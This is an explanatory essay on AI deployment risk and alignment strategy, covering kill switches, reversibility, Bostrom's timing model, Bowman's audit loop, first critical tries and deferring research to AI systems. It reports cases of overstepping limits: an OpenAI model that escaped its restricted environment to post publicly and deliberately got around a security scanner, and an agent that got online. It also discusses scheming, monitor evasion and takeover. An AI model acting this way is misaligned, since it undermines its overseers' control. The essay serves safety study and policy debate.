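The reduction was also modest. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, scored 33% on the same test, so the company still made far more hacking ability permanently available than before. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download page lists 2.8 trillion parameters. Few people own hardware that can run a model this large, but the copies will still exist when such hardware is cheaper.

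For about twelve days, Moonshot could still have changed its mind without losing much. Customers were already using the model, so a longer wait would have delayed only the extra benefits of open weights, such as letting people run and modify the model themselves. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, praised the company's frankness about the reduction but noted that nobody outside could check its figures until the weights were available. Giving independent testers private access to the weights before release would have let them check the figures and ask for a larger reduction while one was still possible.

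### Stopping a model in 35 seconds

According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the company's 35-second stop comes from a central system connected to every research job in which a model produces output, including training, tests and data processing. In the process described by 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If it finds a serious problem, it sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request if not.

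The delay of up to 35 seconds, which OpenAI is trying to eliminate, happens because this software briefly stores earlier permissions. If Control Room breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room is working again. Researchers do not have to build a stop into their own programs, which removes one way the stop could fail. The system does not cover OpenAI's public services, which have separate arrangements for taking a model down.

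The 35 seconds begin only when a person or a monitor decides to stop the job. OpenAI requires a run to stop if staff cannot clear an alert within 30 minutes, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. But *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that a run in September 2026 did not stop automatically when it was expected to, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. A faster switch would have saved little of that time unless it also removed the wait for someone to use it.

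American politicians want emergency stops for released models as well. A bill in Congress would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut down a dangerous system, and California's governor has told officials to advance a "kill switch" for frontier models. Stan reports that experts doubt a switch would be enough. Large models run in data centres around the world. Engineers design these centres to keep working when one part fails, and a developer may not control all of them.

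Even a perfect off switch only prevents further damage. If a model has already sent confidential data to a stranger, stopping it does not get the data back.

### Would the developer really go back?

A developer that can withdraw a model in minutes may still be unwilling to. If thousands of companies have built the model into hospital scheduling, payment systems and customer service, withdrawing it would disrupt all of them at once. Some would switch permanently to a rival, and if the rival's model was no safer, the developer could tell itself that the withdrawal had achieved nothing.

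The company itself can be just as dependent. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked. If the researchers' output stayed the same, switching off the agents would cut total output by about three quarters. The lost work might include the safety research the company needed to fix the problem.

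The waiting example shows how much this matters. Let r be the chance that the developer would actually reverse a failure, at a loss of 5, before it became irreversible. Proceeding now is then worth:

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × [5r + 60 × (1 − r)] = 3 + 5.5r

Going ahead is better than waiting for a perfect test, which is worth 8, only if r, the chance that the developer goes back after a failure, is above about 91%. A developer with even a 10% chance of failing to go back should therefore wait. Dependence can also increase the loss from going back. If that loss rose from 5 to more than 10, waiting would be better even for a developer that was certain to reverse the failure.

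Stopping is easiest before customers depend on a model. OpenAI's two-week training pause in August 2026, announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, concerned models it had not yet released. A developer that wants to keep later steps reversible has to prepare to withdraw a model, for example by keeping an older one ready to take over and writing contracts that allow withdrawal without notice. It could also rehearse working without its agents, since being unable to spare them for a week would show that its internal use is less reversible than it thought.

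### The irreversible costs of delay

Waiting can do permanent damage too. A developer might lose a lead that it never regains, along with whatever influence the lead gave it over its rivals. And if waiting delays an advanced AI system that would have cured a disease, people will die whom the cure would have saved.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes a case for developing superintelligence quickly because about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and superintelligence might prevent most of these deaths. He compares developing it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

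His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If it succeeded and kept everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone. Launching increases life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

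This is true for any x below about 97%. That figure depends heavily on the assumed extension of life. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy to only 60 years, the break-even risk would be about 33%. Neither figure is a recommendation, since the calculation leaves out the option of launching later and how people feel about risk.

Bostrom then assumes that safety research reduces the risk over time. If the initial risk is low, the best choice is usually to launch as soon as possible. If it is higher, the best delay is typically still less than ten years. The best delay is longest when safety research progresses at an intermediate pace, because fast research makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow research makes waiting nearly useless. In this model, never launching is the best choice only when the risk is extremely high and hardly falls.

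Suppose, using invented figures, that the risk is 20% now, 15% after a year and 14% after two years. Waiting the first year raises the chance of success from 80% to 85%, a relative gain of about 6%. Bostrom assumes that people face a constant risk of death before the launch, and a life expectancy of 40 years implies that about 2.5% of them die each year. The first year is therefore worth waiting for, but the second is not, because its relative gain is only about 1.2%.

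However, assuming a constant death rate exaggerates the harm of a short delay. Most people alive now are too young to die soon, and Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of the world's population per year. At that rate, a second year of delay is also worthwhile.

### When to use a delay

Under many of Bostrom's assumptions, the best strategy is to move quickly to artificial general intelligence and then pause briefly before full deployment, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This fits the logic of option value, because the developer would have the actual system to test by then. It also suggests saving a lead for that later pause, since a company can use a six-month lead only once. If a pause today would allow a test that catches 10% of unsound plans, and a pause next year would allow one that catches 50%, only the later pause meets the one-sixth threshold in the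 waiting example.

But the strategy works only if the developer can stop at the right moment. By then, the developer may depend on its AI for research and will face pressure from investors and rivals to continue. Serious harm may also come before deployment, as OpenAI found when one of its models targeted Hugging Face. Bostrom himself warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

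The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom counts only people who are alive today and mostly considers their well-being rather than what they want. Many people care about future generations and would not risk everyone's life for a chance to live to 1,000. Haggstrom guesses that most would find even a 1% risk outrageous, though he cites no survey. He argues that developers should not build superintelligence unless a solid majority of the world's population consents. People who are dying now have not consented to a delay either, but later generations could still choose differently after a delay, which they could not do after extinction.

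In the LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic worried that people would quote the paper as a general argument for speed. Bostrom answered that he would not defend its narrow moral viewpoint as his overall position, but that it might be part of a more plausible view.

Counting future people can reverse the result, because a few decades of delay would be a small part of humanity's possible future, while extinction would end all of it. Bostrom's own 2003 work showed that, on this view, even very long delays can in theory be best if they reduce the risk of extinction. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a forum post, found that a risk of a few percent could still be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. An executive who hopes to live for centuries may therefore have a personal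 reason to launch too early.

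## Can a flawed plan be corrected along the way?

Being able to undo a mistake helps only if somebody notices it and knows what to do differently. Developers rely heavily on being able to do both. They argue that they can build and release AI systems in steps, find each system's failures while they are survivable, and fix them before the next step. On this view, a partial plan is acceptable if developers will find its gaps in time to close them.

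### Iterative deployment

The best-known statement of this argument is OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025). OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive in a sudden jump, from systems that solve toy problems to systems that change the world. A developer that expects such a jump can only practise for it by treating weak systems with more caution than they seem to need, as OpenAI did when it initially withheld its GPT-2 language model. OpenAI now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, an approach it calls "iterative deployment". Each release lets OpenAI learn how people misuse a system and gives society time to adapt.

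OpenAI calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. If a future model's risks outweighed its benefits, the company might limit the model to trusted users, or release tools the model had developed instead of the model itself. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI had already promised to change its plans for continuous deployment significantly if the balance of benefits and harms shifted. The 2025 statement does not specify what evidence would show that the balance had shifted.

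Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, complained that the 2025 statement subtly favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, according to Fortune (2025). A developer that waited for such evidence might get it only from the disaster it was trying to prevent. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* objected that OpenAI's plan relied on unproven assumptions, which OpenAI should take responsibility for proving. Both criticisms put the burden of proof on the developer. If it proceeds because it expects to correct its mistakes, it has to show that it will be able to.

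OpenAI later published an example of the method at work. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work on its own for very long periods, which some staff used under monitoring. Earlier models usually gave up when they hit a restriction, but this one kept trying. In one case, staff had told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and posted them on a public website. In another, it deliberately got around a security scanner. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this kind of behaviour.

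OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one separately. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be minor. OpenAI then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

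### What has to go right

For correction to work, five things have to be true:

1. Dangerous flaws cause visible failures before they cause a catastrophe.
2. Somebody notices the failures.
3. The fix removes the cause and not just the symptom.
4. The developer has time to apply the fix before it takes the next step.
5. What it learns carries over to stronger systems.

OpenAI's model failed early because it was overeager, and an overeager model misbehaves as soon as it can. A power-seeking model that could plan ahead might behave well until it predicted that a bid for power would succeed. The researcher Sam Marks has argued that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to learn. This is plausible for systems that improve gradually, but the early attempts must be clumsy enough for people to recognize.

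Monitoring was necessary to notice the failures, but companies sometimes fail to monitor even their own safeguards. Anthropic, for example, failed to do so when its biological weapons filters were off.

It is harder to tell whether a fix has removed the cause of a failure. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so training them to remember addressed a likely cause of some failures. The new monitor limits the damage from failures whatever their cause, but it doesn't make the model more inclined to follow the rules. If a developer trains a model until it passes a test, the model may have learned only what the test checks.

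OpenAI again gave itself time by pausing in August 2026, when it had its largest reinforcement learning run on hold. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the company considered its original Preparedness Framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own. The pause shows that a developer can stop to catch up, but also that OpenAI's models had outgrown rules less than three years old. A company under more pressure from rivals might not have stopped. OpenAI has since promised to promote international standards for when development should slow or stop, which would make it easier for every developer to take the time it needs.

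The most disputed condition is that lessons from one set of failures help prevent others. One of OpenAI's models targeted Hugging Face in the same month that the company published its example, so fixing one set of failures had not prevented another.

### Bumpers

In 2025, Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, proposed an alignment plan centred on correction. *Putting up Bumpers*, named after the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutters, covers early AGI systems, which would be about as capable as human experts. Bowman doubts that anyone will understand alignment well enough in time to be confident that a particular training method works, and he expects the first attempts to depend on trial and error.

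The developer trains a model with existing methods and audits it several times during training. The audits might examine the model's internal activity, try to provoke bad behaviour, or get the model to respond as something other than its usual assistant character. If an audit finds signs of misalignment, researchers look for the cause, such as a task that rewarded cheating. They rewind the training as far as necessary, change it and try again. Once the model seems well aligned, the developer starts using and monitoring it, and looks for causes again if new signs appear. If the process keeps failing in the same way, the developer has to change plans and explain why alignment seems so hard.

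Bowman hypothesizes that the loop is fairly likely to end after a reasonably small number of attempts, and that a model that gets through it is very likely to be aligned. The main claim behind this is that if an early AGI system is misaligned enough to cause irrecoverable harm, some known technique could probably reveal the misalignment beforehand.

Three further claims explain why developers should give the plan priority. The first is that ordinary training might produce a misaligned model. If it couldn't, the bumpers would be unnecessary. The second is that existing techniques can align early AGI, at least under ideal circumstances. If they couldn't, the loop might never end. The third is that theory will not soon be able to predict which training runs will succeed. If it could, developers could rely on those predictions instead.

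Bowman cites, as evidence that misalignment can be detected, an Anthropic exercise in which several independent methods revealed facts about a model's alignment that ordinary tests did not readily show. Bowman adds that, as of 2025, there was essentially no naturally occurring case of misalignment that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. The absence of such cases is weaker evidence than it sounds, because nobody would know about a flaw that every method had missed and that had not yet done any harm.

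No single method has to be reliable. Bowman thinks that half a dozen, each implemented well, should be enough. To use invented numbers, if each of six methods independently caught half of all misaligned models, together they would catch all but 1 in 64, or about 98%. But if 1 in 10 misaligned models could fool all six methods, perhaps because it could tell when someone was examining it, the methods would catch only about 89%. Adding more methods with the same weakness would barely help.

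Repeating the loop creates another problem, which Bowman calls selection pressure. Each failed attempt removes a model that the bumpers caught, so the process gradually selects for models they do not catch. How much this matters depends on how hard alignment is. In another invented example, the bumpers catch 90% of misaligned models, and the developer keeps training until a model passes. If half of all attempts produce an aligned model, about 9% of the models that pass are misaligned. That share rises to about 66% if only 1 attempt in 20 produces an aligned model. The developer would need about two attempts on average in the easy case and seven in the hard one. A long run of failures is therefore a reason to distrust the model that finally passes.

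The example assumes that the developer learns nothing between attempts. Finding and removing the real cause would make the next model more likely to be aligned, but training away only the visible signs would make the next misaligned model harder to catch. Bowman thinks that a developer with excellent versions of all the bumpers might safely repeat the loop thousands of times, but that one with only two or three might be misled after a handful of attempts.

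Bowman also wants researchers who know every bumper to build misaligned models that try to get past all of them. If a model gets through, the bumpers need work, but if none does, that is only indirect evidence of safety, because the researchers can try only a few of the many ways a model could be misaligned.

The plan may not work for systems that reason much better than people. Existing methods may fail to align them, so the loop of testing and retraining might never end. They may also find ways past the bumpers that no human tester would think of, in which case the loop's ending would be little evidence that they are aligned. Bowman hopes that by then earlier AGI systems will be able to help with the research.

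### Ten generations

A simple calculation shows how much depends on catching flaws in time. Suppose that a developer builds n generations of AI systems. Each has a dangerous flaw with probability p, and the developer catches a flaw in time with probability d. A flaw that it misses leads to disaster. The chance of disaster in one generation is p(1 − d), so if the generations are independent, the chance of getting through all of them is:

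(1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each generation of AI systems has a 20% chance of a serious flaw (p = 0.2), the developer catches 90% of such flaws (d = 0.9), and there are ten generations (n = 10). Each generation then carries a 2% risk of disaster, and the chance of no disaster across all ten is about 82%. If d falls to 0.5 for the last three generations because those systems are better at hiding their flaws, that chance drops to about 63%. Even the 18% risk in the first case is far above the limits in other industries. To keep the total risk below 1 in 10,000, the developer could miss no more than about 1 flaw in 20,000.

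The formula treats the generations as independent, but the same company trains them with similar methods and checks them with similar tests. If every test relies on reading a model's written reasoning, for example, the tests may all fail together when models no longer need to write their reasoning down.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the tests share a blind spot and catch none of the dangerous flaws, and that otherwise they catch 90%. The chance of no disaster is:

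0.9 × 0.98¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 75%

This is worse than 82% because the blind spot lowers the average detection rate to 81%. With that average and no shared cause, the chance of no disaster would be only 68%. Shared causes therefore don't always raise the total risk above what the formula implies, because they also make failures cluster. They do the most harm when the developer estimates d from the flaws it has found, because that estimate leaves out the blind spot.

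A good record can provide some reassurance. If the developer gets through seven generations without a disaster, the probability of the blind spot falls from 10% to about 2.6%, because a blind spot would probably have caused one by then. But if the blind spot causes no harm until the eighth generation, when systems first become able to exploit it, seven good results are just as likely with it as without it, and its probability stays at 10%.

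A more dangerous kind of dependence arises if a flawed system works on its successor's training or on the tests. The missed flaw may not cause a disaster immediately, but it can make the next flaw more likely and harder to catch.

### The first critical try

Yudkowsky and Soares think developers can't correct a flawed plan when success matters most. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divides AI development into Before, when no AI system is able to kill everyone, and After, when at least one is. Developers can learn from failures Before, but a serious failure After leaves nobody to learn from it. The methods that worked Before therefore have to work After on the first attempt.

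An AI system that can take over differs from earlier systems in its situation as well as its ability, because it really has that option. Yudkowsky and Soares compare testing the earlier systems to testing whether a co-worker, Bob, would make a good dictator by letting him play dictator of a small town. Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and can throw him out, so the test reveals little about what he would do with an army. A developer could trick a weaker system into thinking it could take over, but a system that falls for fake weapons is different from one that has built real weapons and understands them. Researchers could also study the system's internal activity, but they would need a theory of how that activity changes as the system becomes far more capable, and they could not test that theory in advance either.

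A plan for correcting mistakes can itself fail. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Yudkowsky (2026) gives the example of the Viking 1 Mars lander. NASA could not send a mechanic to Mars, so its engineers designed the lander to accept new software by radio. In 1982, an update meant to protect the battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive updates, and NASA never regained contact.

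Yudkowsky also argues that gradual change does not guarantee time to correct a flawed plan. In 1940, German troops entered France one unit after another through the Ardennes forest, a gap in the Maginot Line. The French army could watch this happen but could not rebuild its defences before the next unit arrived.

Some readers took Yudkowsky to mean that experiments on weaker systems are useless. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano accused him of switching between two claims, that people must get the first critical try right and that they can learn nothing about alignment beforehand. In 2026, Yudkowsky denied ever making the second claim. His defenders add that his question is whether developers can learn enough beforehand. In *AGI Ruin*, he had written that none of the difficulties would be impossible to solve with a hundred years and unlimited retries. His example was a simple mathematical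 function that makes neural networks much easier to train but took researchers decades to discover. He fears that when developers face the first critical try, they will have only the alignment equivalent of the inferior function that researchers used before.

Carlsmith points out in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024) that having only one try is not alarming in itself. Someone who drinks from a new bottle of water couldn't learn from the mistake if the water contained a deadly poison, but the risk is tiny. People also sometimes succeed at something difficult on the first try, such as landing on the moon, because they have learned enough from similar but less dangerous attempts. The objection that there is only one try therefore depends on the further claim that AI developers can't learn enough in this way. In a related point about the Maginot Line, a commenter on Yudkowsky's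 post noted that Germany also had only one try and won.

Carlsmith also asks whether a critical try has to happen. He defines this as the first time AI systems have a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower everyone if they try. He distinguishes four ways they could have this advantage.

| Who could take over | What would have to happen | Can people avoid getting into this situation? |
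|---|---|---|
| One system on its own | That system tries | Possibly, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single system |
| Several systems working together | They all try, and coordinate | Harder, because people may need some AI systems to restrain others, but preventing coordination would help |
| Several systems acting separately within a short time | They all seek power at around the same time | Harder still, because preventing coordination is not enough |
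| Several systems acting separately over a long time | They all seek power at some point | Easier than over a short time, because people can notice and correct each attempt |

As long as people stay out of all four situations, they can keep learning from failures. Carlsmith thinks they should at least make sure that no single system can ever take over. But he expects that if development continues unabated, some group of systems will eventually be able to take over by coordinating. He adds that people won't necessarily know when the critical try is happening, so a developer can't count on saving its most careful work for that moment.

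### Does it help to take small steps?

Those who favour small steps reply that Before and After need not be far apart. If each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, an aligned system can help people train and monitor its successor. The successor is also weaker than its predecessor for much of its training, so there is time to shape its values while others can still check them. In the analogy, Bob would be a junior employee, a manager and a mayor before anyone made him dictator. If he had bad intentions, he would have to hide them perfectly in all three jobs while still making mistakes at everything else.

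In a 2026 reply to Yudkowsky, Marks accepted that there will be critical tries. Every level of ability carries some probability of an irrecoverable catastrophe, but he thinks preparation with weaker systems can substantially change that probability. The benefit depends on how long developers have with those systems, how well they use the time and how closely the weaker systems resemble the stronger ones. In the generation calculation, Marks expects good preparation to keep d high in the last few generations, while Yudkowsky expects d to collapse.

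Taking smaller steps also means taking more of them. Ten generations with a 2% risk each have about an 82% chance of avoiding disaster, and so do twenty generations with a 1% risk each. Splitting every step in two therefore helps only if it cuts the risk of each step by more than half. It might do so if people can understand a small change much better than a large one, but it might not if a developer uses the shorter steps to justify spending less time checking each one.

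A commenter on Yudkowsky's post noted that the risk also has to fall quickly if the steps never end. As an invented example, suppose the risks are independent and start at 10% for the first generation, then fall to a half, a third, a quarter of that, and so on. The chance of no disaster is about 74% after ten generations and 47% after a thousand, and keeps falling towards zero. If the risk instead halves each generation, the chance never drops below about 81%. Marks expects the number of rounds to be finite, because people will eventually hand over to AI systems that can manage the situation from then on.

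A plan in which each AI system helps align the next depends on every system in the series. A misaligned system could sabotage its successor's training long before it was able to take over. Later systems could then drift away from what people wanted in small steps, each looking much like the last. Checks that do not rely on the previous generation would reduce this danger, but people may find them harder to carry out as the systems surpass human abilities.

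### Do small improvements count?

Even people who agree that correction will be imperfect disagree about whether it is worth making slightly better. Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that humanity was near the flat bottom of the logistic success curve. If x measures the quality of the whole effort, the curve gives the chance of success as:

P = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Adding a fixed amount to x multiplies the odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, by a fixed factor. Doubling the odds raises a 50% chance of success to about 67%, but it raises a 0.1% chance to only about 0.2%.

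Even a pessimist still has reason to make small improvements. Ten improvements that each double the odds would raise the chance from 0.1% to about 51%, and the last few would add so much only because of the earlier ones. Yudkowsky suggested measuring progress by the logarithm of the odds, so that each doubling counts equally. The curve is a stronger argument against a company that treats one modest improvement as a reason to proceed.

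The generation calculation produces a similar pattern without assuming a logistic curve. With a 20% chance of a flaw in each of ten generations, raising d from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the chance of no disaster from 66% to 82%. With a 90% chance of a flaw, raising d from 0.1 to 0.2 leaves the chance of no disaster below 1 in 300,000. The benefit of a ten-point improvement in detection therefore depends heavily on how dangerous each generation is to begin with, and much of the dispute is about that danger.

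Karnofsky (2023), in *Success without dignity*, rejects the idea that humanity is almost certain to fail. He puts the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10% even if the field of AI safety barely grows and makes no surprising discoveries. Aligning systems of roughly human ability might be easy or extremely hard, and he thinks the burden of proof is on those who are sure of disaster. Simple measures might also help more than expected. For example, developers could train some AI systems to argue that others are dangerous, and check a sample of those arguments thoroughly. Karnofsky compares such measures to a bed net with holes, which may still protect someone from malaria.

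Karnofsky takes three objections seriously. AI systems may become far more capable than their supervisors before anyone has aligned systems to help. It may be difficult to build even human-level systems without giving them dangerous ambitions. And a few misaligned systems might cause a catastrophe even if aligned ones greatly outnumber them. He considers each objection less than 50% likely to be true. But if each had a 40% chance of being true and they were independent, there would be a 78% chance that at least one was true. This is compatible with his claim of more than a 10% chance of success, but it is much less reassuring than the individual odds.

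One of his reasons for hope has also weakened since 2023. He counted it as a good sign that the most capable models of the time had gone through very little reinforcement learning, because such training can reward a system for deceiving its supervisors. He guessed that the situation would get worse, and it did, as the run that OpenAI put on hold shows.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky gives an example of the gradual improvement he hopes for. He believes Anthropic's policy pushed many teams to make its models more resistant to jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards, and that the company would not have achieved this otherwise. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. Small improvements like this are easier to justify for misuse than for a misaligned superintelligence. The jailbreak work was aimed at novices who want help with chemical or biological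 weapons, and a partial defence stops some of them. Against a system much more capable than its supervisors, fixing nine out of ten weaknesses might achieve nothing if the system can find the tenth.

### What evidence would help?

Some observations made before the critical try would favour one side, though nobody can settle the question by waiting for the try itself. If small steps work, developers should be able to predict how the next generation of systems will behave. Before training a system, a company could write down how it expects the system to act with new permissions or on much longer tasks, then check those predictions in limited use. Accurate predictions over several generations would support Marks, particularly if they still held when systems gained new abilities, while repeated surprises would support Yudkowsky and Soares.

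Researchers can estimate d directly by planting flaws. One team would build models with hidden flaws, and another would look for them without knowing what they were. If the detection rate stayed high as the models became more capable, correction would look more promising. A falling rate would be an early sign that the developer was approaching Bowman's ceiling. The estimate would probably be too high, because natural flaws may be stranger than any that researchers think to plant.

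It would also matter whether fixes last. A fix has probably addressed the cause if it holds after further training and in situations unlike the one that revealed the problem. If the same behaviour returns in a less visible form, the developer's fixes have left the cause in place.

The record from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI found its long-running model's failures during limited use and reduced them within weeks, which supports the case for correction. But its existing tests had missed those failures, which came from the model's new ability to persist at a task. The UK AI Security Institute found that models are becoming harder to monitor, which suggests that d may be falling, as in the less favourable version of the calculation. All of this evidence comes from Before, and Yudkowsky and Soares would expect even a good record there to reveal little about After.

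A developer that relies on correction should base its case for proceeding on the flaws it expects to catch in its next system rather than those it caught in the last one. It could also decide in advance to stop if planted flaws begin to get past its tests, or if new kinds of failure appear faster than it can trace their causes. It can measure both while stopping is still possible.

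## May a plan leave the hardest part to future AI systems?

Bowman hopes that the AI systems produced by the bumpers plan will help align their more capable successors. Many alignment plans similarly have people handle the next few years and leave the rest to AI systems. Critics object that the work left to AI systems includes the central difficulty, and that a proposal with no answer to it is not really a plan.

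### The missing hard part

Soares raised this objection to a range of research proposals in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022). He expects that at some point an AI system's abilities will begin to generalize very widely, making it good at many things its developer never trained it to do. He calls this the "sharp left turn". He does not expect alignment to generalize as well, so good behaviour from before the turn is likely to break down. The usual illustration is human evolution. Natural selection gave people a sex drive, which reliably produced children until people became clever enough to invent contraception.

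The difficulty is mainly technical. In an earlier post, *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares wrote that working out how to aim a very capable system at anything looks harder than choosing where to aim it. He said he did not think the technical problem was extraordinarily hard. He was pessimistic in large part because almost nobody seemed to be working on the central part of it.

Soares's test is to ask what a plan does about the turn. It can be applied to the bumpers plan, which came three years later. Suppose the audits work and the developer ends up with a well-behaved system of roughly human ability. If the next system's abilities suddenly spread far beyond its predecessor's, nothing in the plan explains why the good behaviour should survive. Retraining would help only if the audits still worked on the new system and people had time to act on them. By this test, the plan may give developers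 better tools for the hard part, but it does not solve it.

Leaving the hardest part unsolved matters more than leaving other gaps if success depends on every part. In a hypothetical plan, five things have to go right. Four have a 95% chance each, and the fifth, surviving the turn, has a 5% chance. If they are independent, the plan has about a 4% chance of success. Perfecting the first four raises it only to 5%, so a developer could make real progress on them for years and barely change the chance of success.

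Someone who doubts that there will be a sharp turn can reject the 5%, but anyone who accepts it needs a reason to think the chance will be higher by the time it matters. The most common reason is that AI systems will be doing the work by then.

### Building a replacement

In *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?*, Clymer (2025) describes the goal of an AI safety researcher as putting oneself out of a job. People would only have to build AI systems that could safely take over the research, rather than work out how to align a superintelligence themselves. This should be easier because systems weaker than a superintelligence are easier to evaluate. The replacements would also be fast. If they worked ten times as fast as people, they would do five years of work in six months.

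Carlsmith gives a more formal argument in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). It concerns an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a system that safely does alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Building an MVP is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if people could build the superintelligence unaided, they could also build an MVP first and then have its help. They might also be able to build an MVP even if they could never build an aligned superintelligence unaided. Starting with an MVP is therefore at least as feasible as building the superintelligence directly, though both could still be out of reach.

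People could keep checking an alignment MVP's research and step in when they found a problem. Deference goes further, because people stop playing a meaningful part in keeping the work safe.

### Conditions for deference

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* sets out what this would require. Redwood, an AI safety research group, has in mind AI systems that do virtually all the work of building their successors, deal with outside dangers and make the strategic decisions. It wants these systems to meet several conditions:

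- They are not scheming, which means secretly working towards aims of their own.
- They let the authorized people modify them and shut them down, and do not try to seize power.
- They are good at the remaining work. This includes aligning their successors, protecting against rival AI projects and terrorists, buying more time, and deciding when to make AI more capable.
- They do this work faithfully even where nobody can check it, as with philosophical questions and long-term strategy.
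- They stay this way through an enormous amount of work. Redwood imagines thousands to hundreds of thousands of copies, each running at perhaps 50 times human speed for months.

Redwood mostly assumes that developers have dealt with scheming separately, although it considers scheming a large part of the difficulty. This raises Soares's objection again in another form. Clymer's post also left preventing scheming for later, and a commenter compared it to instructions for a nuclear reactor that cover the cooling towers but not how to control the uranium. Clymer answered that many people do not yet agree that this is the core of the problem, so it was worth establishing that first.

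If Clymer is right, people only have to make sure that one generation of AI systems, of roughly human ability, is not scheming and can do the remaining alignment work. That is a smaller problem than aligning every future system, but neither proposal solves it.

Redwood says that deferring in a rush would pose huge risks and that more time would be much better. It recommends deference when developers cannot get more time and the alternatives look worse. Its case therefore has the same weakness as other comparative arguments, which is that it can justify more risk the worse the alternatives seem.

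### Why only slightly above the minimum?

If developers do defer to AI systems, Redwood thinks those systems should be only a little more capable than the work requires. Weaker systems are less likely to be scheming and easier to oversee during training. People also have a somewhat better chance of recovering if weaker systems are misaligned, although Redwood does not put much hope in this. A thief or a power-hungry insider could also do less with them.

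Redwood argues that waiting for smarter systems would save little time, even though they would finish the research sooner, because the slow part is the months people need to make the handover safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this preparation takes four months and that the remaining research would take people 40 months. Systems 20 times as fast as people would finish the research in two months, and systems 500 times as fast in about two and a half days. Including preparation, the total would be six months with the slower systems and just over four with the faster ones. The developer would save less than two months by waiting and would face a greater risk of scheming. The weaker systems could also decide later whether to hand over to stronger ones, after far more analysis than people could do.

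Redwood also worries about developers' biases. A handover sounds more frightening than another increase in ability, so a company may call it cautious to keep delaying the handover while making its AI systems more capable.

The weak point is that nobody knows where the minimum is. AI systems improve unevenly, so by the time one has good enough judgment about confusing questions to take over safety research, it may be far better than people at programming and persuasion. Redwood suggests deliberately improving the lagging skills so that systems reach the minimum earlier. Redwood is also unsure whether deference requires systems that learn from as few examples as a top human expert does. If so, those systems could quickly become superhuman by training on far more material than any person sees in a lifetime.

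Much of the disagreement with Soares is about whether AI systems will be able to do top-level alignment research well before their abilities take off. If so, they could prepare for the turn. But if the ability to do that research is part of what causes the turn, developers would have to get through it before they had any help from these systems.

### How good do the systems have to be?

In Clymer's view, a developer should hand the work over to AI systems if they are more trustworthy than the staff they would replace and more capable at everything the work requires. Human overseers are not perfectly safe either, since they can leak secrets, tamper with training data or make mistakes.

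This comparison doesn't show how large the absolute risk is. If human researchers would probably fail to align the next system, slightly better replacements might fail too. The standard can also fall as people become less able to keep up with the work. Clymer imagines agents completing 10,000 four-hour research tasks a day while a human researcher clicks "approve". Almost any well-behaved system would match such weak oversight, so a developer could meet the standard without making its systems any safer.

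Unlike a staff of people, AI systems may also be copies of one model, in which case a single bad argument might persuade them all. Clymer therefore wants systems that are unlikely to fail in the same circumstances, so that they can notice and correct one another's failures.

Under Redwood's bar, the first systems can be imperfect if they would make their successors more aligned, wiser and more competent. Redwood calls this the "Basin of Good Deference", because small errors would shrink over time, like the swings of a ball settling in a bowl. Suppose, for illustration, that each generation has 0.8 times as many flaws as the one before. After ten generations, about 11% of the original number remain. If the factor is 1.2 instead, the number of flaws grows about sixfold. A developer would have to tell these cases apart early, when the difference is still small.

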